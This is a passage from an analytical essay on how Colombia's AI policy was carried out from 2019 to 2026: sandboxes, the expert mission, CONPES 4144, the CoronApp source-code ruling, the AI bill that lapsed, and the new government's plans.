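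Camacho Gutiérrez found only one legal provision on the state's use of AI, in the 2019 law that enacted Duque's national development plan. The provision gave priority to emerging technologies, including AI, that make it easier to deliver public services. Congress had thus encouraged public bodies to use AI without setting specific limits on how they used it.

### The sandboxes

The office wrote a conceptual model for the AI sandboxes requested in the 2019 policy, which Camacho Gutiérrez still listed as a draft in 2022. As an example of the model in use, Muñoz and colleagues describe a trial in which financial institutions tested deposits and withdrawals through cryptocurrency exchanges. They report that the trial gave the industry a chance to study the benefits and risks of these transactions, but they describe no use of AI in it.

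A second sandbox was much closer to the framework's concerns. The Superintendence of Industry and Commerce (SIC), which enforces data protection law, developed it with the office to test "privacy by design and by default" in AI projects. This means building in the protection of personal data from the start and applying the most protective settings unless the user changes them.

The SIC received 17 contributions to its consultation. About 8% of the observations asked for clearer objectives, and some participants did not see why the law made a sandbox necessary. The SIC replied that the 2012 data protection law does not mention privacy by design or by default. Camacho Gutiérrez agreed that this was a gap, but not that it showed a sandbox was the best way to fill it. She was more positive about how the SIC ran the consultation. It announced the opening and closing dates, sorted the comments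 by subject, held workshops and committed to specific improvements, which was considerably more than the presidency had done for the framework.

Her study covers the consultation but not what companies later tested or learned. Muñoz and colleagues do not mention the SIC's sandbox, though they recommend that Colombia consider one like Norway's, in which the data protection authority gives companies and public bodies free advice on AI projects.

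### The expert mission

The government launched the expert mission on 21 October 2021, the same month it published the final framework. Sandra Cortesi, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, led the ten members. They included Urs Gasser, a scholar of technology governance, Malavika Jayaram, Riel Miller and Marcelo Cabrol. CAF, the Inter-American Development Bank and the World Bank supported the mission. In December, CAF (2021) announced that the experts were to produce a roadmap for carrying out the government's AI policy.

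The result was narrower. The members met in plenary four times between November 2021 and May 2022, and divided into groups to work on three projects:

- an online platform to teach the general public about AI;
- a policy laboratory on gender and the future of work, with the state agency iNNpulsa and the Bogotá Chamber of Commerce;
- a roadmap for using AI in ecologically sustainable development, which one member wrote with a team from the Technical University of Munich and the World Bank.

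When the mission closed in July 2022, Gómez Ayerbe and colleagues described all three as being in a first phase of implementation.

The mission's closing document may not fully reflect what the experts thought. Officials from the office and DNP wrote it with Guío Español, who was by then working with the Inter-American Development Bank's network. Muñoz was one of the document's supervisors. The experts contributed ideas and suggestions, but Gómez Ayerbe and colleagues state that the text does not commit any of them to its contents.

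It contains nine groups of recommendations, and employment and education take up the most space. The mission welcomed a programme to train 100,000 programmers but warned against concentrating on a few technical careers, in which Colombians might struggle to compete with foreign workers. It wanted more training that combined AI with medicine, law, the social sciences and creative work. It advised the government to try small policy experiments before paying for new technology parks or universities, because nobody yet knew which measures would work. The document presents Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small piecework tasks, as a model for creating jobs but does not discuss what the work pays.

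Two recommendations would have made the ethical framework considerably stronger. The first is impact assessment of algorithms, which would help communities and other interested parties examine a system and decide whether its use was acceptable. The framework's own assessments left that judgement largely to the body that ran the system. Gómez Ayerbe and colleagues take the recommendation from a 2018 report by the AI Now Institute. They argue that without such a procedure, a government can lose track of how its systems reach decisions, while citizens lose the means to question or appeal them.

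The second is internal and external auditing of algorithms in both the public and private sectors. The final framework left out auditing, but three of its four authors, Guío Español, Gómez and Mujica, helped write the document that recommended it nine months later, and they do not explain the change. By then Duque had only weeks left in office, so any decision to act on the advice would fall to his successor. Gómez Ayerbe and colleagues hoped the next national development plan would draw on the recommendations and that an existing committee on the digital economy would track them.

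The mission also resembled the international council of experts that the 2019 policy had planned for the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution. The presidency published a proposal for the council and replied to public comments on it, but Camacho Gutiérrez still listed the proposal as a draft in 2022. The mission brought in the kind of people such a council would have needed, though the mission's secretariat was in the presidency and it lasted only nine months. The mission may have been a substitute for the council or a separate idea. Neither Gómez Ayerbe and colleagues nor CAF, in its announcement, mention the council.

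## What was carried out and what lasted, 2022–2026

CONPES had set a deadline for every action in the 2019 policy, and most of those deadlines had passed by the time the expert mission gave its advice. The table compares the deadlines with the results for the six AI tasks that the presidency led or shared.

### Deadlines and delivery

| Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity policy | March 2020 | Approved in July 2020 as CONPES 3995 |
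| International council of experts | October 2020 | Proposal still a draft in 2022 |
| Ethical framework | November 2020 | First draft in August 2020, final text in October 2021 |
| Public data infrastructure | December 2020 | Governance model set by decree in 2022 |
| Work plan for the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution | May 2021 | Unconfirmed |
| Help for regulators setting up AI sandboxes | December 2022 | Draft model, and one privacy sandbox with the SIC |

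The cybersecurity policy came about three months late, which is unremarkable because its deadline fell in the month Colombia went into lockdown. Whether the ethical framework was late depends on whether the draft or the final text counts as finishing it. MinTIC and the presidency had to design the framework by November 2020, and Guío Español's draft was out three months before that. But the ministry and the presidency also had to build a consensus among different sectors, and the final text appeared 11 months after the deadline.

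The international council was the clearest failure. The presidency had ten months to arrange the regulatory change that would create it. The centre's strategic committee would then have chosen the members from a list of candidates. Two years after the deadline, only a draft proposal existed.

The data task was the broadest of the six, since it covered every measure needed to create the infrastructure. According to CONPES, Decree 1389 of 2022 established the governance model. In 2025 CONPES still found that public bodies, especially local ones, had little capacity to build or use the infrastructure. The sandbox task ran until four months after Duque left office, so his successor's staff would have had to finish it.

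To measure all this, CONPES scheduled seven progress reports to DNP between December 2019 and December 2022, and a closing report for 30 June 2023. Each body reported on its own tasks, so even a complete set would show only what the bodies said they had done. The results in the table come from the documents themselves and from Camacho Gutiérrez's 2022 study, not from DNP's tracking. DNP also drafted the next national AI policy, CONPES 4144, about 20 months after the closing report was due. Although DNP had collected the progress reports, CONPES 4144's history of earlier policies mentions the 21 actions under the AI objective but not how many were completed.

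### The decree of July 2022

On 22 July 2022, sixteen days before his term ended, Duque issued *Decreto 1263 de 2022* (Ministerio de Tecnologías de la Información y las Comunicaciones, 2022), which set guidelines and standards for digital transformation in the public sector. He based it partly on the law that had enacted his national development plan. The decree gave part of the ethical framework a firmer legal basis. According to CONPES, it repeated some of the framework's mechanisms for applying its principles.

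The decree is probably the framework's most lasting result. It became part of the consolidated regulations for the technology sector and stays there until a government amends or repeals it, whereas a guide on a government website loses its force once officials stop referring to it. But two and a half years later, CONPES found that Colombia had no tools for checking whether anyone applied the framework's mechanisms, so either the decree contained no such check or nobody was using it.

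### The presidency under Petro

Petro replaced Duque's structure for the presidency in *Decreto 2647 de 2022* (Función Pública, 2022). The new structure included advisers' offices for the regions, national reconciliation and human rights. In *Esta es la Presidencia más eficiente, pequeña y austera* (Presidencia de la República, 2022), Mauricio Lizcano, who held Muñoz's old post as director of DAPRE, presented it as saving 23,000 million pesos in 2022. Duque had also cited austerity when he merged the digital transformation office with another in 2021.

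Petro still had an adviser on digital transformation in the presidency, Saúl Kattan. In April 2023 he also named Kattan National Data Coordinator, an unpaid post, in *Decreto 523 de 2023* (Presidencia de la República, 2023). The post probably came from the 2022 data governance model, in which case Petro was filling a job that Duque's government had designed.

Coordination on AI moved to a round table set up in 2023, the Mesa Interinstitucional de IA. DAPRE and DNP led it, and MinTIC, the science ministry and the foreign ministry took part. Duque's office had a written list of functions, but CONPES notes that no formal document defined the round table's scope or its position among the government's other committees.

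### The judgement of CONPES 4144

CONPES approved its new AI policy on 14 February 2025. There it calls the 2019 policy a significant advance and a milestone because it was the first in Colombia to recognise AI as an accelerator of digital transformation. This praise is more for having a policy than for what the policy achieved. CONPES also points out that the 2019 document did not specifically address models for governing AI, meaning who sets the rules, who coordinates and who checks.

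It makes two criticisms of the ethical framework. The first is that the framework predates the boom in generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. This is true but a little unfair to people writing in 2021, and much of the framework still applies, since a public body can check for bias or name a responsible official whatever the technology. The tools would need more work, because most of them are designed for an institution that has chosen a system for a particular purpose and can assess it beforehand. They are poorly suited to an employee asking a general-purpose chatbot for help.

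The second criticism is more damaging. CONPES found no tools for encouraging, verifying or measuring the use of the framework's mechanisms, a gap unrelated to later technology. A working algorithm register would have been an obvious exception, but the council does not mention one when it discusses the framework. The register had probably lapsed by then, or officials did not regard it as a check on anything.

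The framework also seems to have lost standing inside the government. When CONPES lists the ethical principles Colombia has adopted, it names those of the OECD and of UNESCO, whose recommendation Colombia joined in November 2021. It does not list the country's own framework, although the framework appears elsewhere in the policy.

According to the rest of the diagnosis, Colombia had no formal arrangement for governing AI, and its informal groups had not settled how companies, local governments, universities or civil society would take part. The OECD had identified a technical committee on the digital economy as a formal body for coordinating AI policy, but a 2023 decree had since changed the committee's structure and scope. Members of Congress had filed at least seven AI bills in the 2023–2024 session. Some proposed risk-based rules and others relied on self-regulation, which CONPES took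 as a sign that the country had not agreed on its priorities.

Colombia looks better in international rankings, at least on governance. A 2023 Latin American index gave it 73 out of 100 for AI governance but only 35 for research, development and adoption. CONPES attributes the good governance results mainly to existing rules, such as those on data protection, cybersecurity and regulatory experiments. Such rankings may largely reward countries for having the right documents, which would explain how Colombia could score well without being able to verify compliance.

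Petro's government was judging its predecessor and had a reason to find gaps in the old policy, since it was proposing a new one. I would still give its criticisms a good deal of weight. DNP drafted both policies, so it was partly criticising its own work, and several of the faults were in bodies that Petro's government had created or altered. Camacho Gutiérrez and Ulrich Astaiza had also, before 2025, described the lack of enforcement.

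### What the new policy changed

MinTIC and the science ministry now lead the policy. DAPRE is still on the cover, listed last of eight bodies. The policy has 106 actions to be finished by 2030 and is estimated to cost 479,273 million pesos, or roughly 115 million US dollars. That is nearly four times the cost of the 2019 policy, without adjusting for inflation, but spread over about twice as many years. However, the 2019 figure covered digital transformation in general, while the new one is for AI and the infrastructure and skills it needs.

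One line of action on ethics is to develop ways to verify and evaluate how public bodies and companies apply the principles. Including companies restores the wider scope of Guío Español's first draft. Auditing also returned in the science ministry's February 2024 AI roadmap, which, according to CONPES, called for ethical audits.

These are plans, and CONPES 4144 is no more binding than the policy it replaced.

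### The CoronApp ruling

The strongest transparency rule for state software came from a court. During the pandemic, Duque's government released CoronApp, a covid-19 mobile app. A citizen asked for its source code, and the authorities refused. On 26 February 2025, twelve days after CONPES 4144 was approved, the Constitutional Court ordered them to disclose it.

Colombia's 2014 law on access to public information puts the burden of proof on any body that wants to withhold information. The Corte Constitucional ruled in *Sentencia T-067/25* (2025) that the authorities had not proved that disclosure would cause the harm required to justify secrecy. It also found that they had prevented the citizen and society from scrutinising the application properly and in time by withholding the code. According to the law firm OlarteMoure's *Algorithmic transparency*, the court found no threat to information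 security or to the confidentiality of users' data.

The Corte Constitucional also criticised the lower courts for accepting, without weighing the matter properly, that the state could refuse access when a question was technical or the law unclear. It held that such doubt should favour disclosure.

The ruling went well beyond the ethical framework, which had let public bodies decide for themselves what to disclose. Citizens could now rely on a constitutional right to information, and a public body had to justify any refusal. The decision came too late to be of much practical use for CoronApp itself, since the emergency was long over.

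The court also ordered wider measures, and on 30 September 2025 the inspector general and the ombudswoman responded with a joint directive, *Estandares sobre transparencia algorítmica para los sistemas algorítmicos utilizados por el Estado* (Procuraduría General de la Nación y Defensoría del Pueblo, 2025). The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that the directive covers every body subject to the 2014 law. These bodies must publish information about the algorithmic systems they use, and their contractors must also follow the directive. When someone asks about source code, the body must supply either the code or an explanation of it.

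That last choice could become a loophole, because an explanation is much harder to check than the code. But the directive requires public bodies to do what Muñoz's office had encouraged, and the inspector general can discipline officials.

### The failure of the AI bill

Congress has not passed an AI law. Petro's government wanted one that would classify AI systems by risk and create an authority to supervise them. Lozano (2026), in *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley*, reports that the bill combined more than 13 proposals and that Petro sent Congress a message of urgency, which is supposed to speed up debate. The bill lapsed on 19 June 2026 without a debate or a vote.

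The technology industry's association had asked Congress to shelve the bill, arguing that 91.8% of Colombian companies are small or medium-sized and that only 2.4% of those use AI. These figures don't obviously support shelving it. If so few of these companies use AI, rules for high-risk systems would burden few of them today, although they might discourage others from adopting it.

Sergio Michelsen, a lawyer quoted in Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026), explained that Congress could not resume the old bill where it had stopped and would need a new text and a full set of debates. By August there was a new bill, Bill 025 of 2026, which repeated most of the old one, with some changes to the principles on local knowledge and free competition. Another lawyer, Lorenzo Villegas-Carrasquilla, expected the new government not to support it as it stood, because such regulation could harm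 the industry.

In early October Lozano counted two bills before Congress and complained that neither began with a serious study of employment. Under the 2019 policy, the labour ministry was supposed to study the effect of AI on jobs by December 2020.

Muñoz's position on a binding law is uncertain. His current institutes' profiles of him describe his career, not his current opinions. Supporting a law would not be a complete reversal, because he, Tamayo and Guio ended their 2021 paper by recommending firmer regulation. They also worried a great deal about discouraging companies, so opposing this particular bill would be just as consistent with the paper.

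### The government of August 2026

Abelardo de la Espriella became president in August 2026 with plans for a much smaller state. Ibañez Pita (2026) reported in *De La Espriella anunció eliminación de 229 cargos para ahorrar $10.000 millones* that in July, as president-elect, he had announced he would cut 229 posts in the presidency and turn it into a "centre of executive coordination". Some of the presidency's powers would go to ministries and other bodies with a legal mandate, according to Aristegui Noticias' *De la Espriella eliminará agencias presidenciales y reemplazará la figura del comisionado* (2026). A specialist office like the one Muñoz ran would fit awkwardly with that plan, unless the president counted AI policy as part of executive coordination.

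De la Espriella, like Duque, turned to a businessman for advice on AI. On 18 September he named David Vélez, founder and chief executive of the digital bank Nu, as his main AI adviser, according to ABC Color's *De la Espriella nombra al CEO de Nu como su asesor* (2026). Muñoz had left business for a full-time government post with formal functions, whereas Vélez is unpaid and still runs a bank that Colombian authorities regulate. The government will therefore need clear rules on conflicts of interest if he advises on AI in finance.

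De la Espriella also promised to make AI a state policy, meaning one that should outlast a single government, according to Radio Santa Fe's *De La Espriella proyecta convertir a Colombia en el primer país* (2026). His stated aims included a "smaller, efficient and modern" state, as Murcia (2026) wrote in *David Vélez será asesor ad honorem del Gobierno para impulsar la IA*. Colombia already had an AI policy, CONPES 4144, that was supposed to run until 2030, but the new government's plans could disrupt it. At the end of October, El Espectador's *Estos serían los ministerios que fusionaría y las entidades que eliminaría* (2026) described a proposal to cut the number of state bodies from 209 to 104. It would merge the science ministry, one of the two leading CONPES 4144, with the education ministry.
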